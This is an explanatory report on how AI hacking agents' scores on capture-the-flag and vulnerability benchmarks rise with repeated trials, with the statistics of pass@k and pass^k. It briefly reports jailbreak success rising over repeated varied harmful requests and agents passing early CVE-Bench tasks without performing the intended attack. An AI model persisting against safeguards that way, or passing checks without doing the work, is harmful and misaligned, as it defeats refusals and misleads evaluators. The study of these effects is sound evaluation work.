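# How AI agents' success rates on cyber benchmarks change with the number of trials per task

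## What counts as a trial, and what do single-trial and best-of-k scores measure?

An AI agent for cybersecurity is a language model that works inside software called a scaffold, which gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the output. Evaluators measure an agent's hacking skill on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of security tasks with an automatic check for success, and usually report the share of tasks the agent solved. That share depends on how many tries each task gets, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may fail a task once but solve it on a second run with the same settings. An evaluator who runs every task ten times and counts a task as solved if any run succeeds will nearly always report a higher share than one who runs every task once.

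To compare two published scores, a reader has to know what counted as a trial and how the evaluator combined the trials into one number, but papers are often imprecise about both.

### The tasks

Many cyber benchmarks borrow their tasks from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, in which human teams look for weaknesses in deliberately flawed programs and websites. A team proves success by recovering a hidden string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 professional-level CTF tasks from four competitions: 17 from HackTheBox, 12 from SekaiCTF, 9 from Glacier and 2 from HKCert. The fastest human team needed 2 minutes for the easiest task and 24 hours and 54 minutes for the hardest.

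Each Cybench task consists of a description, starter files and an evaluator program that scores the agent 1 if it finds the flag and 0 otherwise. In each round of the original agent's run, the model read its memory (the opening prompt plus the last three exchanges) and wrote a command, the scaffold ran the command in an isolated environment, and the output went into memory. The run ended when the agent submitted an answer or after 15 rounds. Under these limits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of eight models, solved 17.5% of the tasks. Two years later, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) measured GPT-5.5 at 94.1% on a 39-task version under much looser limits.

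*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. It uses 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, drawn from the records of Google's automated bug-finding service OSS-Fuzz. The agent gets a short description of the flaw and the unrepaired source code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. The evaluator runs that input on the program before and after the repair. The input must crash the unrepaired version but not the repaired one, which shows that the agent triggered the described flaw and not a different one.

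Cyber ranges are larger tasks in which an agent must complete a chain of steps in a simulated network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses The Last Ones, a 32-step range from the UK AI Security Institute. A run's score is the proportion of steps completed. To compute a score that counts solved tasks, an evaluator must first choose how many steps count as solving the range, such as all 32.

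### Why two trials on the same task differ

A trial is one run of an agent on one task, starting with a clean environment and an empty memory and ending when the agent succeeds or reaches a limit. Papers also call it an attempt, a rollout, a trajectory or an epoch.

The obvious source of variation is sampling. At each step the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (word fragments) and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws less likely ones. Runs differ even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, point to floating-point rounding, parallel hardware and the way servers batch requests, all of which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked. Timing effects in the environment may add more variation.

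A single different token matters more for an agent than for a model answering one question, because the agent reads its own earlier output and the results of its earlier commands before every new step. A small early difference can therefore change everything that follows. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, with ten runs of each combination on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Across these 60,000 trials, pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to pursue different strategies. One model, Qwen3-32B, scored between 19.8% and 25.2% across runs with identical settings at temperature 0. The size of the spread may not carry over to hacking, since these were coding tasks and fairly modest models, but the mechanism should, because CTF agents also run in a loop that feeds their output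 back to them.

### Trials, submissions and turns

The word "attempt" has at least three uses in this literature. They are easiest to see in the cyber agent procedure in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent acts, sees the result, adds the action and result to its memory, and acts again, for up to N rounds. If the task is still unsolved, the outer loop clears the memory and restarts the agent, up to k times.

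An independent trial is one pass through the outer loop, and the agent carries nothing it learned in a failed trial into the next one. The "k" in best-of-k is the number of these trials, and the mathematics of repeated trials applies only to them.

A submission is an answer that the agent hands in during a trial. The original Cybench agent's trial ended with its first answer, whereas a CyberGym agent can submit an input, read the program's response and submit an adjusted input. The agent remembers its earlier submissions within a trial and can build on them, so they are not independent draws. Extra submissions can still raise a score. In one Cybench task, the agent's local copy of the files contains a dummy flag and only the server holds the real one. An agent that submits the dummy fails if the rules allow one submission, but can keep looking if they allow three. McFadyen and colleagues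 allowed up to 999 submissions per trial on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, and repeated submission improved results on all five. They did not run that analysis on their cyber tasks.

Evaluators cap the length of a single trial in turns or tokens. The cap was 15 turns in the original Cybench experiments, 100 turns in CyberGym, and 50 million tokens for each of the 71 CTF tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' report. A higher cap lets the agent continue the same attempt for longer with its memory intact, or summarised once it exceeds what the model can read at once, whereas a further trial makes the agent start again without that memory.

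Two papers that report Cybench scores use "attempt" to mean different things. Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave their agents three trials per task in one set of experiments, which they called "3 attempts", and kept the best result for each task. GPT-4o scored 17.5% on this best-of-three measure, against 12.5% in the single-attempt experiment, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17.5% in both. Kassianik and colleagues (2026) also allowed three attempts, but these were submissions within a single trial. They separately ran three trials of every task and averaged the outcomes, so their scores are average single-trial success rates. They also stopped any trial that exceeded a spending cap, which was $2.10 in most of their runs. The cap affects scores even when the number of trials and submissions stays the same. DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 76.1% when they counted only successes that cost at most $0.80,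 and 86.4% at the full cap.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Suppose that an agent has a probability p of solving a particular task in one trial. This per-task success rate differs from task to task. Three scores follow from it:

- pass@1 is the average of p over all tasks.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent trials succeeds, averaged over tasks. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for a single task it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.
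- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k trials succeed, averaged over tasks. For a single task it equals p^k.

Averaging over tasks comes last. Averaging p first and then raising it to a power generally gives the wrong answer, because tasks differ in difficulty.

The name pass@1 misleads people because it refers to the chance of success in one trial, not to the number of trials the evaluator ran to estimate that chance. One trial per task gives an estimate of pass@1, and averaging ten trials per task gives a better one. Kassianik and colleagues' pass@1 of 94.1% for GPT-5.5 is an average over three trials per task, which is why it works out at 36.7 solved tasks out of 39 rather than a whole number. Bjarnason and colleagues complain that most papers estimate pass@1 from a single run, and that too few state the number of runs.

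An evaluator who runs several trials per task can compute all three scores from the same data. For example, 5,000 trials of the model DeepSWE-preview in the scaffold R2E-Gym, one of the combinations in the software-repair study, gave a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Pass@1 measures how often a single trial succeeds, pass@5 measures the share of tasks solved in at least one of five trials, and pass^5 measures the share solved in all five.

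*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k trials of a task. It was designed for customer-service agents, which need to serve every customer correctly. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single trial, but only about 25% in all of eight trials. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) has since used pass^k to test the security of agents under attack, counting a trial as a success if the agent broke none of the task's security rules. Pass@k and pass^k are equal when k is 1, and researchers still dispute which is more useful for agents that do the attacking.

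### Best-of-k needs something to pick the best

"Best-of-k" and "pass@k" are often interchangeable, but their definitions differ. A best-of-k procedure makes k tries and returns one of them, while pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k tries succeeds. The two give the same result when a person or program can identify a successful try.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex models on 164 short programming problems. One version solved 37.7% of them with a single sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% when a problem counted as solved if any sample passed the unit tests. When the researchers instead chose one of the 100 without using the tests, taking the sample to which the model had assigned the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain from 100 samples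 therefore came from having a verifier, meaning a way to tell whether a try succeeded.

CTF tasks have an excellent verifier, because a flag is either right or wrong. Wei and colleagues' claim that cybersecurity tasks inherently have perfect verifiers seems too strong, though. In CyberGym, the evaluator has the repaired version of the program, but in the main version of the task the agent does not. The agent can see that its input caused a crash but cannot be sure it was the right crash. Wang and colleagues found 759 submitted inputs that also crashed the repaired versions. The benchmark's scoring can pick the successful trial out of k, but someone with only the agent's view would sometimes pick a wrong one.

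### Estimating the scores from a limited number of trials

Nobody observes p directly. An evaluator runs n trials on a task, sees c successes, and has to estimate pass@k from those two numbers. The crudest way is to run exactly k trials and note whether any succeeded. This is right on average, but it varies a lot from one batch to the next. Chen and colleagues instead run more trials than k (200 per problem, for k up to 100) and use the formula

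pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula counts draws. Put the n trials in a hat and take out k of them without putting any back. There are C(n, k) possible handfuls, and C(n − c, k) of them consist entirely of failures. The fraction is therefore the chance of a handful with no success in it, and one minus the fraction is the chance of a handful with at least one. The result for the benchmark is the average over tasks. Yao and colleagues count the opposite case for pass^k, the handfuls made up entirely of successes: C(c, k) / C(n, k).

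If an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 trials on a task, its pass@1 is 30%. Its pass@5 is the share of five-trial combinations that contain at least one success. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten trials, and 21 of them (8.3%) include only failures, so pass@5 is 91.7%. Its pass^2 is the share of pairs in which both trials succeed, which is 3 of 45, or 6.7%.

It is tempting to skip the counting and plug the observed 30% into the formula for a known p. For pass@5 that gives 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, or 83.2%, more than eight points lower. The gap grows with k at first:

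| k | pass@k by counting draws | pass@k by plugging in 30% | pass^k by counting draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 53.3% | 51.0% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 65.7% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 91.7% | 83.2% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 94.2% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues explain that the plug-in formula gives too low an estimate because it is equivalent to drawing trials with replacement. The same failure can be drawn twice, so a sample of five often contains only three or four different trials and is less likely to include a success. Without replacement, each failure drawn leaves fewer failures to draw. If seven of ten trials failed, the chance of drawing five failures in a row is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, which is smaller than the 0.7⁵ that the plug-in formula uses.

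If p were exactly 30%, the plug-in figure of 83.2% would be correct. But 3 out of 10 is only an estimate of p, and errors in that estimate do not cancel once the formula raises it to a power. If an agent with a true rate of 30% is run in many batches of ten, a batch with one success gives a plug-in pass@5 of 41.0%, about 42 points below the true value, while a batch with five gives 96.9%, about 14 points above it. Over all possible batches, the plug-in estimate averages about 76% and the draw-counting estimate averages the correct 83.2%. For pass^k, the plug-in estimate is too high on average. With 3 successes in 10 trials, it puts pass^2 at 0.3 squared, or 9%, compared with 6.7% from counting pairs.

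The counting formula is right on average, but its estimate for any one task can be imprecise. The bottom row of the table gives a pass@8 of 100% because only seven of the ten trials failed, so any eight of them include at least one success. An agent with a true success rate of 30% would still fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time.

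## Why does the success rate rise with more trials, and what shape does the curve have?

A best-of-k score can rise but never fall as k grows, because another trial may solve a task that earlier trials failed but can't undo an earlier success. How much the score rises depends on which tasks the agent fails and how often. Two agents with the same pass@1 can be more than 60 percentage points apart after ten trials.

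### A single task

For a single task with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The kth trial only matters if all the earlier ones failed, so it adds p(1 − p)^(k−1) to the score. At p = 30%, the first trial adds 30 percentage points, the second 21, the third 14.7, and the tenth only 1.2. Pass@10 is then 97.2%.

On a hard task, returns take many more trials to diminish. At p = 1%, ten trials give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, nearly ten times the single-trial rate. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) derives the general rule that pass@k never exceeds k times p and stays close to that limit while k times p is small. The curve bends once k gets near 1/p, which is about 100 trials at p = 1% and about 1,000 at p = 0.1%. At that point, the agent has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

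In every case the failure probability falls exponentially, since each trial multiplies it by the same factor, 1 − p.

### Averaging over tasks

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these single-task curves, so its shape depends on how p varies from task to task. Take three invented benchmarks on which an agent has the same pass@1 of 30%:

- On the equal-difficulty benchmark, every task has p = 30%.
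- On the mixed benchmark, 20% of the tasks have p = 90%, 40% have p = 30%, and the remaining 40% have p = 0.
- On the all-or-nothing benchmark, 30% of the tasks have p = 100% and the rest have p = 0.

| k | Equal-difficulty | Mixed | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 40.2% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 58.9% | 30.0% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% |

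On the mixed benchmark at k = 10, the easy tasks contribute 20 percentage points to the success rate, the middling ones 38.9 (40% of 97.2%), and the impossible ones none.

The agent succeeds equally often in all three cases. With 100 tasks and ten trials each, it succeeds in about 300 of the 1,000 trials. On the all-or-nothing benchmark, those successes all come from 30 tasks, ten per task, while on the equal-difficulty benchmark they are spread across 97 tasks. Pass@10 counts each solved task once, however often the agent solved it. For any given pass@1, equal difficulty produces the highest possible pass@k and all-or-nothing the lowest, so an agent with a pass@1 of 30% can have a pass@10 anywhere from 30% to 97%.

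Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Bang for the Buck* that a task the agent has already failed is more likely to be a hard one. On the mixed benchmark, the average p of the unsolved tasks therefore drops from 30% at the start to 14.6% after one trial and 4.3% after five. On the equal-difficulty benchmark, it stays at 30% throughout.

Real agents' success rates vary widely from task to task. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of 25 banking tasks with eight attempts at each, one model (Sol) fully passed 8 tasks every time, 12 sometimes and 5 never. No single value of p could plausibly produce that result. For 8 of the 25 tasks to have perfect records, p would have to be about 87%, and an agent with that rate would fail all eight attempts at a task only about once in ten million tasks. The benchmark is small and doesn't test hacking, but there is little reason to expect CTF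 tasks to be more alike, since they took human teams anywhere from two minutes to a day.

### When many tasks are very hard

Instead of a few groups of tasks, suppose that p varies continuously. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is

f(p) = p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

where a and b are positive numbers that set the shape, and B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean of p is a/(a + b). A small a puts many tasks close to p = 0, and a small b puts many close to p = 1.

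The share of tasks still unsolved after k trials is the average of (1 − p)^k. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only changes the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + k − 1, so the result has the same form as before, and the total is

unsolved share = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

Levi (2024) derived this result in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* by placing the distribution on the failure probability, which swaps the roles of the two parameters.

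The ratio is easier to understand as a product with one factor per trial. Among tasks that have survived j failed trials, the average success rate is a/(a + b + j). The next trial therefore leaves a fraction 1 − a/(a + b + j) of them unsolved. After many trials the success rate is roughly a/j: it keeps shrinking as the easier tasks drop out. Multiplying all these factors together gives an unsolved share that falls roughly as k^(−a), which is a power law. (The constant in front is Γ(a + b)/Γ(b), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions.)

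With a = 0.3 and b = 0.7, the mean is again 30%, so the agent solves 30% of the tasks with one trial. It solves 61.8% with ten, 80.7% with 100 and 90.3% with 1,000. Beyond ten trials, each tenfold increase roughly halves the unsolved share, from 38% to 19% to just under 10%. On the equal-difficulty benchmark, two extra trials would roughly halve the unsolved share.

A sum of exponentials can fall this slowly because the rates differ widely between tasks. After 100 trials, a task with p = 10% has a 0.003% chance of still being unsolved, while a task with p = 0.1% has a 90% chance. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of tasks with p below about 1/k. When an evaluator goes from 100 trials to 1,000 in the example with a = 0.3, about two thirds of the gain comes from tasks with p between 0.1% and 1%. Tasks with lower p go from mostly unsolved to mostly solved at a higher k, so the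 shape of the benchmark's curve depends on how many tasks there are at each level of difficulty.

This result does not require an exact Beta distribution. Meir and colleagues prove that any density behaving like p^(a−1) near zero leads to an unsolved share proportional to k^(−a) for large k. The easier tasks affect the start of the curve but not its final slope. Meir and colleagues also point out that when a is below 1, the average number of trials needed to solve a randomly chosen task is infinite, because the nearly hopeless tasks dominate the average.

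If each tenfold range of p, such as 0.01 to 0.1, contains the same number of tasks, then every tenfold increase in k solves about the same number of additional tasks. The score therefore rises in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of k, until k passes 1/p for the hardest tasks.

### Repeated sampling up to 10,000 times

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to these curves with experiments on tasks unrelated to hacking. It sampled language models up to 10,000 times per problem on two sets of mathematics word problems, one of formal proofs and one of competitive programming problems. It also took 250 samples per task on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software-repair tasks. Each of those samples was a complete agent run, so this part of the experiment is the closest to a cyber evaluation.

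On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's success rate rose from 15.9% with one trial to 56% with 250 trials. The best single-trial system at the time solved 43%. Weak models gained the most in relative terms. Over 10,000 samples, Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming problems, and Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on the harder of the two mathematics sets. The last figure calls for some care, because a problem counted as solved if any sample reached the right final answer, and a weak model has many chances to guess it in 10,000 samples.

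Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with

pass@k ≈ exp(a k^b)

where a and b are now fitted constants, unrelated to the Beta parameters. For a score that rises towards 100%, both must be negative. (Wei and colleagues, who quote the formula in their work on cyber agents, make b negative but also put a minus sign in front of it, which would have the score fall as k grows.) The formula says that the logarithm of pass@k shrinks towards zero as a power of k. Once the agent solves most tasks, minus the logarithm of pass@k is almost equal to the unsolved share, so the formula and the k^(−a) law describe the same behaviour. Levi fitted the Beta version to the same data and found a Beta parameter a of typically about 0.35, at which halving the unsolved share takes about seven times as many trials.

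Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the fits are less exact than the scaling laws for training, and that some curves, such as the one for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the formal proofs, do not follow the formula closely. They also noticed that models of the same family trace similar curves on a logarithmic axis, shifted sideways. A small model and a large one from the same family therefore have to multiply their samples by about the same factor to get from one score to a given higher one.

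### Where the power law comes from

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, started from a finding that seems contradictory: single problems have exponential curves, but their average follows a power law. They used the Pythia models' results on 128 mathematics problems and data from jailbreaking, where someone varies a harmful request until a model complies. The jailbreaking data covered 159 requests to several commercial and open models.

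They proved the result derived above in both directions. If the density of p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, minus the logarithm of pass@k falls as k^(−b) for large k. A uniform spread of p, for example, gives k^(−1). Conversely, under mild conditions, a curve that falls as k^(−b) implies a density of that form. A power law in the benchmark's score therefore depends on how p is distributed among the hardest tasks.

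They also plotted the curve for each problem separately and found the exponential fall that the theory predicts. This is weak evidence for the theory because they estimated each curve with the draw-counting formula of Chen and colleagues, which uses only the number of successes, c, in n trials. When k is much smaller than n, that formula gives nearly 1 − (1 − c/n)^k for any data, even if the trials influenced one another. The distribution of p across problems is better evidence. For most models it had the long tail of very low success rates that the theory requires, and exponents computed from that distribution agreed closely with exponents fitted directly to the Pythia curves.

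The exception, Llama 3 8B Instruct, also fits this explanation. Jailbreaking success against it rose faster than any power law, and it was the only model jailbroken on every request within the allowed 10,000 attempts. It had no tail of nearly impossible requests to slow the rise.

The fitted exponents for Pythia run from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest, so the larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in samples. For Pythia-160M, the fitted curve gives a success rate of 0.14% at one sample, about half the measured 0.27%. It is proportionally closer at 10,000 samples, where it gives 61% and the measured rate is 57%.

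The power law need not hold for every benchmark or every k. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that it keeps appearing because benchmark designers deliberately choose tasks with a spread of difficulty, and because researchers are more likely to write about a neat pattern. A small benchmark cannot follow it for long. Cybench has 40 tasks, each worth 2.5 percentage points, so its expected curve is an average of 40 exponentials. Once k is well past 1/p, where p is the agent's per-trial success rate on the hardest task it can solve at all, the curve is nearly flat. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) add in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that power laws usually apply only at large k, so they are a poor guide for extrapolating from a few trials per task.

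### The ceiling

If an agent has p = 0 on a share s of the tasks, no number of trials takes its score above 1 − s. The mixed benchmark stops at 60% for this reason. The general formula becomes

pass@k = (1 − s) × (1 − average of (1 − p)^k over the remaining tasks)

Levi's model includes such a factor, but Brown and colleagues' formula does not. With negative constants, their formula approaches 100% on any benchmark as the number of trials grows, so it must eventually overestimate the success rate if some tasks are impossible.

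For a model that answers in a single piece of text, p is hardly ever exactly zero. Brown and colleagues note that a model that gives every possible sequence some probability would solve every problem with unlimited samples. In practice, a p of one in a billion is effectively zero, and all eight Pythia models solved none of the 140 programming problems, even with 10,000 samples per problem. An agent's p can be exactly zero, for instance when a task needs a tool that the environment lacks or more steps than the turn limit allows.

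Sometimes an agent fails every trial because the task itself is faulty. Llama-3-70B-Instruct was marked correct at least once in 10,000 tries on all but one of a sample of 128 grade-school math problems, and the answer key for that problem was wrong. Wei and colleagues removed 10 of the 100 tasks in InterCode CTF, a benchmark built from a high-school hacking competition, because they were unsolvable. With those tasks included, no agent could have scored more than 90%.

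A few trials per task are not enough to show where the ceiling is. The mixed benchmark and the Beta benchmark with a = 0.3 both have a pass@1 of 30%, and their scores stay nearly equal at k = 2 (40.2% and 40.5%) and k = 5 (53.3% and 53.4%). By then the mixed benchmark is close to its limit of 60%, while the Beta benchmark reaches 81% at 100 trials and has no limit short of 100%. Even ten trials usually can't distinguish an agent with p = 1% on a task from one with no chance, because the first agent will also fail all ten about 90% of the time.

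A ceiling also applies only to one model in one set-up. A longer turn limit or further training may raise the success rate on some tasks above zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model, and neither predicts nor bounds what the model could do after more training.

### What the formulas assume

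All of this assumes that the trials on a task are independent, that they take place under identical conditions, and that the verifier is correct. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models agent runs as chains of random steps, also lists independent and identically distributed trials as a condition for interpreting pass@k.

Trials can still be independent when an agent takes the same wrong approach in nearly all of them, because each trial is a fresh draw and the agent's fixed habit shows up as a low p. But the habit affects how p is spread across tasks. An agent that behaves almost identically every time has p near 0 or near 1 on each task, as in the all-or-nothing benchmark, so extra trials help it little. This is why Wei and colleagues say that the benefit of repeated sampling on cyber tasks depends mainly on how diverse the samples are. Brown and colleagues tried four temperature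 settings on 50 of the software-repair tasks before choosing a rather high one, 1.6.

Real dependence arises when trials share something that varies from one batch to the next. For example, an agent might have a 60% chance of solving a task when a service in the test environment starts properly and no chance when it doesn't. If the service starts half the time, the average success rate is 30%. If the environment restarts for every trial, pass@10 is 97.2%, as before. If all ten trials run on one copy of the environment, the service works for all of them or none, and pass@10 is only 50%. Pass@1 is 30% in both cases, so even a correct single-trial score can't reveal the problem. The calculation is the same as for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, with good and bad batches in their place.

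Levi models correlation between trials by replacing k with a smaller "effective" number of trials. In one version of his formula, the second trial counts as half a trial, the third as a third, and so on, so ten trials count as 2.9 independent ones. At p = 30%, pass@10 would then be 65%. He found that this model, with a single p for all tasks, also approximates the measured curves well at large k. We therefore can't tell from a benchmark's curve alone whether it flattens because some tasks are very hard or because the trials resemble each other. Brown and colleagues drew their samples independently, which favours task difficulty as the explanation in their data.

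Few researchers have tested whether an agent's successes and failures are independent of each other. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested whether a failure in one mission made failure in the next more likely. Across 19 combinations of agent and experimental condition, the strongest correlation between neighbouring missions was about 0.05, too weak to change any of the paper's conclusions. That is mildly reassuring, but the missions were not repeated trials of one task, where a shared environment would make results most dependent on each other.

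Dependence between trials can also raise the success rate. An agent that reads notes on its earlier failures may succeed more often than the formula predicts, because its p rises from one trial to the next. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods from their analysis. But some targets change after a failed attempt, for example by locking an account, and Wei and colleagues set k to 1 for those.

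Verifier errors can raise or lower the measured success rate. With a verifier that wrongly accepts 1% of failed trials, an agent would appear to solve 63% of a set of impossible tasks after 100 trials. A verifier that rejects correct work lowers p, or sets it to zero if it rejects every solution the agent can find. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks gave inconsistent results on the same solution, and that the tests for 35 of 122 programming problems rejected solutions the dataset lists as correct. Leaving out the SWE-bench Lite tasks with inconsistent tests did not change the trend.

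## How much do scores on cyber benchmarks rise with more trials?

Extra trials have raised scores on cyber benchmarks by between 0.3 and 22.5 percentage points. The largest gain came from ten trials on hacking tasks written for high-school students, and the smallest from sixteen trials on real web applications whose flaws the agent had to find itself. The gain depends on how many tasks an agent solves only some of the time, which varies widely between benchmarks.

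### Ten trials on high-school hacking tasks

Wei and colleagues published the most detailed curve of scores against number of trials. They ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, in the scaffold that comes with NYU CTF, a benchmark of 200 tasks from New York University's annual student competition. They tested this agent on NYU CTF, Cybench and InterCode CTF, with 12 trials of up to 20 rounds per task. They split the 90 usable InterCode tasks into 54 for development and 36 for testing, with a similar mix of difficulty in each.

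On the 36 test tasks, the agent solved 58.1% with one trial, 68.0% with two, 75.4% with five and 80.6% with ten. Each doubling of the number of trials, k, reduced the share of unsolved tasks by about a fifth, and the tenth trial added only 0.8 points. If every task had been equally hard, two trials would have solved 82%. The unsolved share fell roughly as k^(−1/3), and the size of that exponent is close to the 0.35 that Levi found for mathematics and programming problems. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the data cover only 36 tasks and ten trials.

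The paper's headline result is a relative gain of more than 40% on this test set, using 8 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor at a cost of under $36. That raises the score from 58% with a single trial to a little over 81%. It is the best result among several strategies, which include longer trials, rewriting the prompt after each failure, and training the model further. Ten independent trials with no other change gave a relative gain of 39%, nearly as much.

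Wei and colleagues also sorted the unsolved tasks by cause of failure and found that more trials reduced some kinds of failure much more than others. The average number of tasks left unsolved because the scaffold could not parse the agent's output fell from 2.38 after one trial to 0.10 after ten. The average number on which the agent ran out of rounds fell from 6.72 to 2.80, while the number on which it kept issuing the same command fell only from 0.89 to 0.80. An agent that makes a formatting error will probably avoid it on the next trial, but one that gets stuck repeating a command seems to get stuck on the same task nearly every time.

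Models often solve an InterCode CTF task in some trials but not others. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise in which government AI institutes ran two unnamed open models ten times on each of 79 InterCode tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per trial. One model had mixed results on 45 of the tasks (57%), and the other on 39 (49%). For the first model, the share of tasks solved at least once (pass@10) was therefore 57 points higher than the share solved every time (pass^10). The institutes averaged the trials and did not produce a best-of-k curve, but Seah and colleagues suggest that future exercises consider pass@k.

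### Harder tasks and smaller gains

In a single trial, the Qwen model solved 3.3% of NYU CTF and 6.5% of Cybench. Its scores on both benchmarks rose with more trials per task, with diminishing returns. These scores are now dated; GPT-5.5 solves almost all of Cybench.

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, measured pass@k for another weak family of models, Qwen3, before and after training. They used a language model to turn competitors' published accounts of how they had solved old CTF challenges into 9,464 simulated agent runs, then trained the Qwen3 models on these runs. They tested models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on InterCode CTF, NYU CTF and Cybench, for k from 1 to 5, with at most 40 turns per trial. On 192 NYU CTF tasks, the trained 14-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 7.7% with one trial to 9.6% with two, while the untrained model's rose from 2.0%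 to 3.0%.

Pass^2, the share of tasks solved in both of two trials, can be calculated from these figures. It equals twice pass@1 minus pass@2, because adding up the successes of two trials counts the tasks solved in both twice. Pass^2 is 5.8% for the trained model and 1.0% for the untrained one, so when the trained model solved a task, it had about a 75% chance of solving it again on a second trial, compared with about 50% for the untrained model.

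Zhuo and colleagues think their curves fit earlier work on software agents, in which repeated sampling helped only models whose attempts were diverse and well reasoned. Their results don't support this very well. The second trial raised the untrained model's score by half and the trained model's by only a quarter, although the trained model gained more in absolute terms. Zhuo and colleagues also suggest that the first few trials capture most of the useful approaches, because the curves flatten as the number of trials nears five. Five trials can't establish that, because curves also flatten early when a benchmark has a long tail of very hard tasks.

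The gain from more trials may also depend on temperature. Zhuo and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for these curves so that trials would vary. In a separate single run at temperature 0, the trained model solved 9.9% of the NYU CTF tasks, about as many as it solved with two trials at 0.6. That run could have been lucky, but raising the temperature may lower the success rate of the first trial enough that the second only makes up for the loss.

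In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran up to 16 trials per task. They tested a deliberately minimal agent with four open-weight models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B) on three benchmarks: NYU CTF, AutoPenBench and a revised version of CVE-Bench. AutoPenBench has 33 penetration-testing scenarios, in which the agent attacks a system as a hired tester would. *CVE-Bench* (2025) has 40 real web-application vulnerabilities with severity ratings of at least 9.0 out of 10. The agent gets a description of the flaw in the one-day setting and has to find the flaw itself in the zero-day setting.

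The average scores of the four models were:

| Benchmark | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF | 19.3% | 24.9% | 25.7% |
| AutoPenBench | 32.4% | 43.7% | 44.7% |
| CVE-Bench v2.1, zero-day | 14.9% | 16.6% | 16.9% |
| CVE-Bench v2.1, one-day | 18.9% | 27.0% | 30.6% |

The benchmark version affects how these scores compare with older ones. *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang) found that agents could pass some tasks in the first version without performing the intended attack. Stricter grading cut success rates by up to 32.5%.

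Fan and colleagues conclude that the agent's score saturates after four trials, since the next twelve added only 1.4 points on average. This conclusion is fair for three of the four rows, where the average gain was 0.7 points, but not for the one-day tasks, where it was 3.6 points. MiniMax-M2.5's score on those tasks rose from 24.6% with 4 trials to 30.0% with 16.

The two CVE-Bench rows use the same 40 applications and the same models. Running sixteen trials instead of one added 2.0 points when the agents had to find the flaw themselves and 11.7 when they were given a description of it. Without the description, the agents solved each task nearly always or never. Qwen3-235B was the most extreme case. It solved six of the 40 tasks in about 98% of trials and never solved the others, so its score rose only from 14.7% to 15.0%. This is very close to the invented all-or-nothing benchmark in the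 previous section. The description seems to have made some previously unsolved tasks solvable in some trials, and those are the tasks where extra trials help.

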